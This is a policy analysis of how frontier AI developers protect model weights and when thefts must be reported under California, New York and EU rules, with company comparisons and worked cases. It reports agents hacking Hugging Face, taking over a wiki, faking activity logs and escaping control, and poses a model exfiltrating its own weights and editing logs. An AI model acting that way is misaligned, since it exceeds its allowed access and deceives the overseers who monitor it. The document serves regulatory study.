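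Google accepts that powerful states might want to steal cyber models but argues that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm after a theft. It concludes that stronger security is probably not worth the loss of innovation. This argument is weaker if a state steals a model secretly, because software companies and other possible victims may not realise that they need to prepare. Google's reasoning is also in some tension with the Code, which requires a signatory to include every attacker it expects. Possible interest from states is not quite the same as an expected attack, but the AI Office could reasonably ask Google to explain the difference.

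The trigger for Level 3 could also come late, because a model reaches that level only once its use has accelerated AI progress, and RAND's SL3 controls take six to 12 months to introduce. To prevent a delay, Google sets an "alert threshold" before each critical level and prepares a response when a model crosses that threshold. Whether this gives the company enough time depends on how early the alert comes, and the framework does not give a figure.

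Google's framework also lets it accept weaker protection than it recommends if it decides that existing security is adequate, for instance because it matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities or risks. If a Google model qualified for Level 3 but a rival protected an equally capable model only at Level 2, Google could choose Level 2 and still follow its framework.

A reasonable argument for this exception is that a thief who wants a certain capability will probably go after the least protected model that has it, so better security at Google alone may achieve little. But a rival could make the same argument by pointing to Google's weaker protection. The exception also makes the framework hard to violate, since an Attorney General would have to show that Google never made the required judgement or did not honestly believe it.

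### Reasons for the 2026 changes

Meta published an article with its revised framework, saying it wanted its protections to keep pace with more capable models. Google included a change log with one line on Level 2+, which says this level protects against non-state actors and insiders. The GovAI review noted that this version was the first without a press release.

Google's line probably satisfies SB 53 for a change that strengthens protection, since it at least states a purpose. It does not explain why SL2 had become inadequate or why Google stopped short of SL3. OpenAI has promised to document material changes and its reasons for them in a change log within 30 days, the legal deadline.

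### Independent grades and comparisons

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly grades AI companies. For the 2026 edition, seven experts examined public evidence up to 3 June and answers to a survey that five of the nine companies completed. They graded each company from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks, and the Institute averaged their grades. The table compares the safety framework grades with those in the previous edition, its *AI Safety Index* (2025).

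| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not included | F |

The panel found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. xAI's June framework appeared too late for the panel to consider.

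These grades are weak evidence about weight security. The area covers how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, and none of the Index's 37 indicators is specifically about weights. Google's grade fell even though it had raised its recommended security in April, while Alibaba's rose although, according to the Future of Life Institute, it still had not published a framework. The experts also choose how much each indicator counts, so a small change in grade may not reflect a change in a company's practices.

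The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (November 2025) gives a closer comparison, setting five company policies beside the Code, including Commitment 6 on security. OpenAI has since added its legal framework, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have revised the policies used in the comparison. METR's December 2025 comparison shows which subjects companies have in common, but it also uses older policies for those four companies.

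### What readers can check

Anyone can compare versions of a framework to see whether a company has removed a control or made a promise vaguer, but only if the old versions are dated and still available. Google lists all four versions of its framework by date on the Google DeepMind website. OpenAI's document is undated, which makes it harder to establish which promises applied on a particular day.

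Customers may also be able to check security certificates. OpenAI cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, two common forms of outside review, and Anthropic offers similar documents through its Trust Center. But these documents are weak evidence that a company could stop an OC3 group.

Readers cannot check most of the facts that would matter in a theft. OpenAI and Google do not disclose how many people can access the weights, how many copies exist or how often simulated attackers have managed to steal a copy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

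Someone reading OpenAI's framework before the company's internal cyber tests could have learned that it used sandboxes, but not whether they would work. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during those tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This does not mean that any weights left the company. It is also debatable whether the incident contradicted the framework, because a promise to restrict outgoing connections "by default" allows exceptions, and OpenAI could truthfully say it used sandboxes even if they had flaws.

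## When unauthorized access to weights must be reported

Outsiders can see very little of how developers guard their weights, so reports of breaches could be some of the best evidence available. California and New York will probably receive few of these reports, because both states generally require a developer to report stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured. The EU Code lists the theft of weights among the events that signatories must report, even if no one is injured, but this does not fit well with the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident.

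### The injury test in California and New York

The two states define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, as the texts published by AGORA and the New York State Senate show. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
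- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it

The item on weights covers reading and changing them as well as copying them. It does not use the word "unreleased", so a developer cannot avoid it by arguing that the model was already on sale. The item applies only if someone is injured, but a minor injury to one person is enough. If a thief posted the weights of the world's most capable model online, this item would not require the developer to tell either state until someone was injured as a result.

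A theft probably "results in" an injury when the thief uses the model to plan an attack, even though the thief's own decisions come in between. Copied weights injure nobody until someone runs them, so excluding such injuries would leave the item with almost nothing to cover. A developer might still argue that "results in" requires a closer link, because the definition of catastrophic risk uses the looser phrase "materially contribute".

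The catastrophic risk item is the only one that covers property damage. To count, an incident must cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a thief let a stolen model attack companies on its own, the developer would have to report the incident if it caused $2 billion in damage, but not if it caused $600 million and nobody was hurt. Even the $2 billion attack might not count if a criminal gang closely directed the model, because humans would then have been overseeing it.

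Only the deception item requires no harm. It depends on what the model does, so an ordinary theft of weights by people does not meet it.

Both acts also require an urgent warning when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty applies only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident, so it does not close the gap. A developer that discovered terrorists had stolen its weights and were about to use them would have no duty under this rule to warn anyone.

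### California's wider definition for employees

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers contains a second definition. Its item on weights also covers events that result in "damage to, or loss of, property", and it applies to any foundation model, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. New York's amended act has no whistleblower chapter.

The wider definition mainly affects which employees the chapter protects, and does not expand what a developer must report. The chapter protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who works to stop competitors from stealing weights might not qualify under a definition limited to death and injury, but has a better claim under this one.

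It is debatable whether a theft of weights is itself a loss of property. The developer still has its copy, but the weights may lose much of the value that came from their secrecy. SB 53's reporting chapter expressly counts intangible property, while the whistleblower chapter leaves "property" undefined. Neither chapter counts a fall in the value of the company's shares. If lost secrecy counts as a loss of property, nearly every theft of weights is a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter.

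An employee who reports a theft to the Attorney General is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. The theft of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might well meet the first test. A theft that succeeded because the company had ignored its own framework would meet the second. The state could therefore learn from an employee about a theft that the company had no duty to report.

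### What New York's 2025 text would have covered

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to report certain incidents even if they had caused no injury. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), these included the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. The requirement also covered unauthorised use of a model, autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of controls, including limits on who can modify a model.

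Any of these events counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's largely autonomous crimes. The developer therefore had to consider what a thief could do with the model. The theft of a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would almost certainly have counted, but the theft of an old model weaker than free alternatives probably would not, because it would have given the thief no new dangerous capability.

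Under this test, a company that wanted to keep a theft quiet could have claimed that the evidence of increased risk was too weak to be "demonstrable". The Attorney General could have challenged that claim with the company's own tests of the model, whereas under the current law there is nothing to challenge until someone is injured. The New York State Legislature had included the same list of weight incidents in the bill's first print, and the list remained until the March 2026 amendment removed it.

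### The Code's list and the AI Act's definition

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

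Theft of weights is not on the list. Recital 115, as published by the European Commission, refers to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". That wording fits the use of a stolen model better than the copying of its weights.

Measure 9.3 of the Code, in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, sets reporting deadlines for different events. Nearly all of these events are harms the Act already lists, but the measure adds "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The glossary defines exfiltration broadly enough to include unauthorised access to weights and to a model's "associated assets".

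A signatory could argue that this addition only sets a deadline and does not make a harmless theft reportable. The glossary does not define "serious incident", and it gives the Act's definitions priority over any other interpretation of the Code. On this reading, the deadline for breaches applies only when a breach also causes one of the Act's harms. For example, if thieves used a stolen model to destroy a company's systems, the signatory would have five days to report instead of the 15 that normally apply to property damage. A theft with no known harm would be a "near miss", the Code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they assess risk, but the Code does not require a separate report on each one.

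The broader reading is more natural because the drafters named the exfiltration of weights as an example of a reportable breach without requiring any further harm. That reading also suits the Code's aim of reducing systemic risk. Commentators also read it this way. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* includes exfiltration in its description of serious incidents, and *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, gives a five-day deadline for reporting it. A cautious signatory should report a theft. But the Code is voluntary, so a fine would have to be based on the Act, where the argument for the narrower reading is stronger.

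One way to reconcile the two texts is to treat the theft as serious harm to property. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) suggests how this might work, although it covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models. Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A developer can still use its model after someone copies it, so an ordinary theft does not fit well. Tampering fits better, unless the developer has a clean backup. For a model that cost $200 million to train, 5% would be $10 million, and restoring a backup should cost far less.

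The same draft aims, where possible, to align incident monitoring with the framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD separates incidents, which cause actual harm, from "hazards", which could cause it. Stolen weights that nobody has yet misused would be a hazard, which again suggests that the Act's definition does not cover them.

The Commission has published a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) dates it to 4 November 2025 and describes it as a way to show compliance with the Act's reporting duty, using the information that the Code requires. The Commission therefore seems to regard the Code as a good guide to that duty, but the form does not settle which events count as serious incidents.

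Companies' reporting since then has been mixed. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about agents that had used a German wiki as a noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Investigators attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, some of which had also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. None of this clearly amounts to a harm listed in Article 3(49), so OpenAI may have read its duty broadly or been careful. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had filed no formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems", and noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

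The legal scholar Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but that it may not cover future incidents. The AI Office's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents could clarify the duty to report, although lawyers dispute the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*).

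### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six events involving a frontier model. The last column shows what a developer that has not signed the Code would probably have to report.

| Event | California and New York | New York's 2025 text | EU Code | AI Act's definition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state copies the weights; no known harm | No | Yes, if the model is dangerous enough | Yes | Probably not |
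| An employee takes the weights to a rival | No | Only if this increases the risk of critical harm | Yes | Probably not |
| A model copies its weights outside during a test | Only if it deceived its developer and the other conditions for that item are met | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| An outsider uses an unreleased model with stolen credentials but never reaches the weights | No | Yes, if there is evidence of increased risk | Probably, if the breach is serious | Probably not |
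| Stolen weights contribute to injuries eight months later | Yes, after the injuries | Yes, at the time of the theft if the model is dangerous enough | Yes, at the time of the theft | Yes, after the injuries, if they are serious |
| Someone alters the weights in place | Only if this leads to injury, catastrophic harm or qualifying deception by the model | Probably, as a failure of controls | Probably | Only if it causes a listed harm |

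Theft by a foreign government is probably the most worrying of these events, but neither state law requires anyone to report it. The government would probably keep the stolen model secret, so investigators may never connect any eventual harm to the theft.

The Code defines exfiltration as the work of the model itself or an "unauthorised actor", so an employee with permission to use the weights could claim to be authorised. That claim should fail, because permission to use weights does not include permission to give them to a competitor. Under New York's 2025 text, whether the incident had to be reported would have depended on the competitor. The risk to the public might hardly have changed if the competitor already had an equally capable model and similar safeguards, but it could have increased greatly if the competitor planned to publish the weights.

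When a model copies its own weights out, whether state laws require the developer to report it depends on how the model does so. During a test of hacking skills, a model might escape its sandbox, send its weights to an outside server and edit the logs to hide the transfer. The developer would have to report this, because the test was not designed to elicit the deception and a copy beyond the developer's reach probably shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the test was designed to find out whether the model would deceive its monitors, the exemption would probably apply, even though real weights had left the developer's control. If the model used a connection that someone had carelessly left open, and hid nothing, there might be no deception to report. A developer with weak controls could therefore have less to report, because its model would have less need to deceive anyone.

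Many tests of this behaviour could use a dummy file in place of the real weights. Copying a dummy file is not exfiltration under the Code, but the developer may learn just as much about what the model would do with the real weights.

In the case of the stolen credentials, the developer might not have to report the intrusion under either state law even if it led to injuries. Both laws define a model weight as a numerical parameter, and someone who only sends questions to a model never sees its parameters. If the intruder used an unreleased model to make a poison that injured ten people, the item on weights would not apply, and ten injuries are too few for the catastrophic risk item. The state could argue that the developer had lost control of its model, but "loss of control" usually refers to a model acting outside human direction. The 2025 text covered unauthorised use separately. The Code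 does not mention such use, but its list of serious breaches is open-ended.

Timing matters most in the fifth case. Suppose a developer discovers on 3 March that someone has stolen its weights, and an attack using them injures three people on 1 November. A signatory of the Code should report the theft by 8 March. Under these laws, the developer would not have to report to California or New York until November, and then only if it connected the attack to its model. However, the state laws cover any bodily injury, while the AI Act requires serious harm to health. If the three people had only minor cuts, the states would require a report but the Act's definition alone would not.

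Tampering could become reportable in California and New York through the deception item, which applies regardless of why a model deceives its developer. If an intruder altered the weights so that the model hid dangerous behaviour from the company's monitoring, the developer might have to report the deception even though it did not have to report the intrusion. Under the Code, an outsider who changes the weights has also exfiltrated them, because the glossary counts unauthorised access as exfiltration. It is less clear whether sabotage by an employee with permission to edit the weights counts as exfiltration, though it could still be a serious cybersecurity breach.

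### Whether reporting should wait for harm

SB 53's findings do not explain why the item on weights requires an injury, but one likely reason is to avoid trivial reports. "Unauthorized access" could cover very minor events, such as an engineer opening a file a day after her permission should have expired, and a large developer might have many of these each year. The European Commission's draft guidance similarly justifies its focus on serious incidents on the grounds that authorities could otherwise receive information that requires no action from them.

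This is a good reason to exclude minor lapses in access, but not confirmed thefts. RAND knew of very few leaks of leading models, and a developer cannot report a theft it has not discovered. A rule limited to weights that had left the developer's control would probably produce only a handful of reports a year.

The reports themselves could also be dangerous. A report may reveal the flaw a thief used before the developer has fixed it, and a state office that collected such reports would be an attractive target for hackers. California's legislature recognised that incident reports might contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", but it gave this as a reason to keep reports out of public records rather than to receive fewer of them. New York keeps them confidential too. The required description of an incident is only a "short and plain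 statement", so a developer could report a theft without explaining how to repeat it.

California's Office of Emergency Services is not going to recover stolen weights from a foreign intelligence service, but SB 53 allows it to pass a report of the theft to the federal government.

A report made only after an injury comes too late to contain the theft, because the thief may have had months to copy the weights, remove the model's safeguards and share it with others. An early report might allow the police to seize a rented server before the weights spread further. It could also prompt other developers to check whether they use the same compromised supplier, and give software companies time to prepare for attacks that use a model with known abilities. These steps would often fail against a capable state, but the warning would be useful to other developers even if nobody recovered the stolen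 copy.

The injury test also fits poorly with the California legislature's purpose, stated in its findings, of keeping authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A stolen model is such a risk even before anyone uses it.

Proving that stolen weights led to an injury is also difficult. A thief runs the stolen model on other machines, so the developer has no logs of its use. Attackers rarely disclose their tools, and victims may not know that an AI model was involved. So even if the stolen model hurts someone, the developer may never learn enough to have a duty to report.

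Companies may tell governments voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission about hacking incidents involving their models before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is encouraging but limited evidence that developers would report thefts of weights, because the models had broken into other organisations' systems and the victims could have disclosed the incidents themselves. The developer and the thief may be the only ones who know about a theft of weights.

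New York's 2025 text handled most of these problems better than the current state laws do, because it excluded harmless events based on how much danger they posed, not on whether anyone had been hurt. The Code's approach is simpler for thefts, since a signatory does not have to estimate the increase in risk before reporting. A sensible rule could combine the two by requiring a report of every confirmed transfer of weights and applying the risk test to lesser events such as unauthorised access.

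New York's oversight office might be able to use its rulemaking power to restore part of the broader definition the state gave up. A developer could object that the legislature replaced that definition deliberately and that an agency may not bring it back. In California, the legislature would have to change the definition. Until then, a developer could go further by making a binding promise in its framework to notify both states of any theft.

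## How and when a report is made

Once a theft of weights becomes reportable, a developer has 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. A company that has signed the EU Code has five days to tell the AI Office. Each period starts when the developer learns of the theft, not when it happens, so a well-hidden intrusion can go unreported for months without the developer missing a deadline.

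### One theft, day by day

Suppose an intruder steals a model's weights in January 2027, after New York's act has taken effect. The developer has signed the Code, and both state laws apply to it.

- 12 January: The intruder copies the weights. Nobody notices.
- 1 June: An engineer looking through old network logs finds a large transfer that nobody can explain.
- 9 June: Investigators confirm that the transfer contained the weights.
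- 14 June: The initial report to the AI Office is due.
- 22 June: A security firm gives the developer good evidence that a gang used the stolen model to plan a poisoning that injured two people.
- 25 June: The report to New York is due.
- 28 June: The developer's own analysis confirms that the gang used its model.
- 7 July: The report to California is due, counting from 22 June.
- 12 July and 9 August: Updates to the AI Office are due, because signatories must send one at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved.
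- 30 August: The developer considers the incident resolved. Its final report to the AI Office is due within 60 days, by 29 October.

New York gets its report 12 days before California does, a small difference given that both reports arrive more than five months after the theft.

It is unclear when a theft of weights is "resolved", since the developer cannot retrieve the stolen copy. A developer would probably say the incident was resolved once it had closed the intruder's route and finished investigating. The AI Office could reply that the incident continues as long as the thieves are using the model.

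Both states have a shorter deadline for emergencies. If the developer also learned on 22 June that the gang was about to poison more people, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Neither law names a specific authority, but both refer to "any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction", which could mean the local police or the FBI. The laws leave some doubt about whether this warning replaces the ordinary report, because they make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the urgent one. A developer should send both, because otherwise the state offices that collect reports might never hear about the most dangerous incidents.

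The Code has no 24-hour rule. Its shortest deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

### What starts each clock

In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it, according to the copy of SB 53 published by AGORA, but the act does not define discovery. A theft generally qualifies only if the stolen copy injures someone, so learning of the theft on 9 June does not start the 15 days. The developer must also learn of the injuries and their link to its model. It could argue that it discovered this only on 28 June, when its own analysis removed the doubt, and that it therefore has until 13 July to report.

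New York's wording leaves less room for that argument. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, the 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second test depends on what the developer knows, so the developer cannot delay the report by declining to conclude that an incident has occurred.

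The act does not expressly say which of the two moments counts when they fall on different days, but the earlier date is the better reading. If a developer could use the later one, 28 June, and report by 1 July, a slow investigation would give it more time to report, and the reasonable-belief test would matter only to companies that never reached a determination.

Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report after it becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. A suspicion can be enough to start the five days if it is reasonably likely to be right. For example, an engineer's discovery of an unexplained transfer on 1 June probably does not meet that test, because the transfer could be a backup. If the engineer also sees that the transfer came from a server holding the weights and went to an unknown address, the developer might have to report by 6 June.

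None of these rules specifies whose knowledge within a company counts. An analyst may see the evidence days before the company's lawyers do. DWT advises developers to have internal procedures for distinguishing technical bugs from critical safety incidents in time to meet New York's deadline.

None of them starts the reporting period when a careful developer would have noticed the theft, either. A company that deletes its network logs after 30 days might never find the January transfer, and would then have nothing to report. RAND found that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so this is a bigger problem than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days.

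A developer can also learn about its own incident from the victim. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED. A reporting deadline that ran from the intrusion might have expired before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

New facts can make an old event reportable. Mission Local (2026) reports that on 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, an independent report by METR described agents faking parts of their activity logs. That finding strengthens the case that the models had deceived their developer, although the deception item also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.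 If OpenAI had concluded that the new facts met the whole test, it would have had 15 days from discovering them to report the event.

### What a report must contain

California and New York ask for the same four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

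For the January theft, the developer might cover nearly all the required content in two sentences, stating that an intruder copied the weights of a frontier model on 12 January and that a gang used them to plan a poisoning that injured two people. The developer would not have to explain how the intruder got in, whether other copies were at risk or what steps it had taken in response. It may file an amended report if it learns more, but neither law requires it to.

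Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list questions that such a report on the Hugging Face attack would probably have left open, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long detection took and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. These questions would matter just as much after a theft of weights. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a fast report would interfere with containing an incident, the law could require a simple notice first and a fuller account later.

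The Code already works much like this. A signatory's initial report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The signatory also records anything it does not yet know. Later reports add an analysis of the causes. For the January theft, the AI Office should therefore eventually learn how the intruder reached the weights and which defences failed, but the two states might not.

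New York could narrow the gap through its rulemaking power. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) says California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Companies may hesitate to put details in writing if a report looks like a confession. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that signatories to the Code recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Under New York's act, a large developer that reports a theft keeps its right to argue that someone else, such as the thief, is responsible for the harm.

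### Who may read the reports

In California, developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially to Cal OES through a secure portal, which the agency describes on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The agency must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. In New York, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, a regulator that DWT notes has been prominent in cybersecurity for almost a decade.

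| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the report | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Who else may see it | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies, including the Attorney General | Other authorities, under the AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Confidentiality rules apply |
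| Yearly summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | None in the Code |

Before sharing a report, California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office "may consider" the same risks, so it has more freedom to share reports. It must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, who can sue the developer.

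Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Under California's exemption, a journalist who asks Cal OES for a report on a theft can expect a refusal. But such exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold a document rather than requiring it to. If California sent the report to a federal agency, federal law would govern public access to that agency's copy.

Secrecy also depends on how well the state protects its own files. SB 53 requires California to let only staff with a specific need to know see reports related to internal use of models, and to guard those reports against unauthorised access. It is debatable whether this covers a report on the theft of a model that the developer used only in-house. The rule appears beside the duty to send regular summaries of internal risks, but the words "any reports" are broad enough to include a theft report as well. SB 53 has no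 equivalent rule for reports of thefts unrelated to internal use.

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed a suitable agreement. Arnold and Llerena see this as a possible way for American officials to learn about incidents that US law does not require anyone to report. For example, the Commission could tell them about a theft from a Californian company that seemed harmless.

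### What the public eventually learns

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. It sends the report to the legislature and the governor, and leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's Attorney General will produce a similar report on what employees have disclosed. New York's yearly report starts in 2028 and may also recommend changes to the act.

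These reports will probably contain very little about stolen weights. So few companies count as frontier developers that even a vague description of one theft could identify the victim, which gives officials a reason to publish only the number of incidents. If California reports none for 2026, readers will not know whether no reportable incidents occurred or companies failed to report them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing of the committee she chairs that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

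### Reporting under federal rules instead

California can let developers follow a federal reporting regime instead of its own. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will comply with SB 53's reporting rules by meeting the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates the state law, even if the federal document is only guidance.

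California could approve a federal regime even if it requires no report to the state, so the state might never hear about a theft directly. New York's version avoids this by requiring developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it.

California has probably not designated a federal alternative to its own reporting rules. Cal OES's reporting page does not mention one, and without a comprehensive federal AI law there is no obvious candidate. The agreement that major AI companies signed with the White House in 2026 is nonbinding, and a general promise to develop AI responsibly would not qualify without reporting standards that match California's. A federal incident-reporting law could change this quickly.

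### Breach rules outside the AI laws

General cybersecurity rules could require companies to report some thefts that the AI laws do not cover. In the United States, a company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident on the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K within four business days of determining that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. The disclosure is public and is required even if nobody is injured. A company whose main asset is one model would have difficulty arguing that the model's theft was immaterial. Google's parent, Alphabet, would have a stronger argument because training one model costs little relative to its annual revenue. The rule does not apply to developers without publicly traded securities.

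The EU's network-security law, the NIS2 Directive, requires covered companies to warn national authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. For cloud providers and several other digital businesses, the Commission's implementing rules count an incident as significant if it could lead to the exfiltration of trade secrets, a category that secret weights fit well. It is harder to say whether a developer is a covered company. Google runs a large cloud business, but a company that only sells access to its own models could dispute that it provides a cloud service.

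Privacy laws are less useful when model weights are stolen, because they generally require notice only when a breach exposes personal data. They would apply if the thief also took customers' conversations.

Complying with one of these rules would not excuse a developer from another. New York's act states that its duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

### What companies reported in 2026

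OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their models' intrusions before making them public, officials said on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act. According to The Indian Express, the officials said the companies had informed them "bilaterally" and that the Commission had not yet decided whether to follow up more formally. The Act's duty to report serious incidents already applied, but the officials did not describe the briefings as serious incident reports.

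The clearest case of a formal report is the one OpenAI sent about the German wiki DseWiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed it on 7 September. The agents had been active from 11 May to 2 July, but the spokesman would not say when the report arrived, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Hennis adds that nobody has identified the provision under which OpenAI filed it. Without the date and the provision, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had a deadline or met it.

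| Event | Who heard from the company | Under which duty | Access to a frontier model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | European Commission, before OpenAI went public | Unclear in the EU; California says its law required no report | None reported |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | European Commission, before Anthropic went public | Unclear in the EU; apparently none in California | None reported |
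| OpenAI's agents take over DseWiki | European Commission, on an undisclosed date | Not stated; apparently none in California | None reported |
| OpenAI loses control of agents more than 80 times in testing | California's Attorney General | The Attorney General's investigation, not SB 53's reporting rule | Unknown for the undisclosed cases |

New York's act had not yet taken effect, so it required no reports of any of these events.

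Hugging Face hosts models as well as datasets, but the only customer content the agents accessed there was five datasets, according to the company's own reconstruction, reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI responded with several security changes, including tighter controls over model weights. Because it also strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring at the same time, the tighter controls are not evidence that anyone had reached its weights.

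The last row of the table is the least certain. In a lawsuit on 16 November, California alleged that OpenAI had admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by then, according to the complaint. The allegations are unproven, and losing control of an agent does not mean that it attacked anyone or accessed any weights. But more than 50 of these incidents remain undisclosed, and the state learned the total through its investigation.

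## Who checks that the security measures exist and work

Governments get most of their information about how a developer protects its weights from the developer itself. Companies that have signed the EU Code must describe their security to the AI Office in detail, but those with enough in-house expertise don't need an outside review. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California and New York have no routine inspections, so a company's failure to follow its security plan may stay hidden until an employee reports it or the state investigates.

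### The Model Report

Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.3 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, the part on security must contain:

- the Security Goal
- every security measure the company has put in place
- an explanation of how these measures meet the Goal, including how far they follow international standards or guidance such as RAND's report
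- a justification for each listed control that the company has replaced with something else

The report must also outline any new security measures planned for the models that the company will develop over the next six months.

The AI Office sees much more than the public does. A developer can remove trade secrets from the framework it publishes in California, but Measure 7.7 allows redactions in the Model Report to the Office only where national security law requires them. Signatories must also give the Office their full framework within five business days of confirming it.

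If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver its full report, including the security details, up to 15 business days after launching a model, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the company considers the model's risks acceptable, but it need not cover security. A developer that launched a model on 1 March 2027 could therefore wait until 22 March to describe how it protects the weights.

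There is a bigger gap before launch, because the duty to protect weights applies throughout development but the Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. While a company trains a model or uses it only in-house, the AI Office may have only the framework, which describes in general terms what security each capability tier needs.

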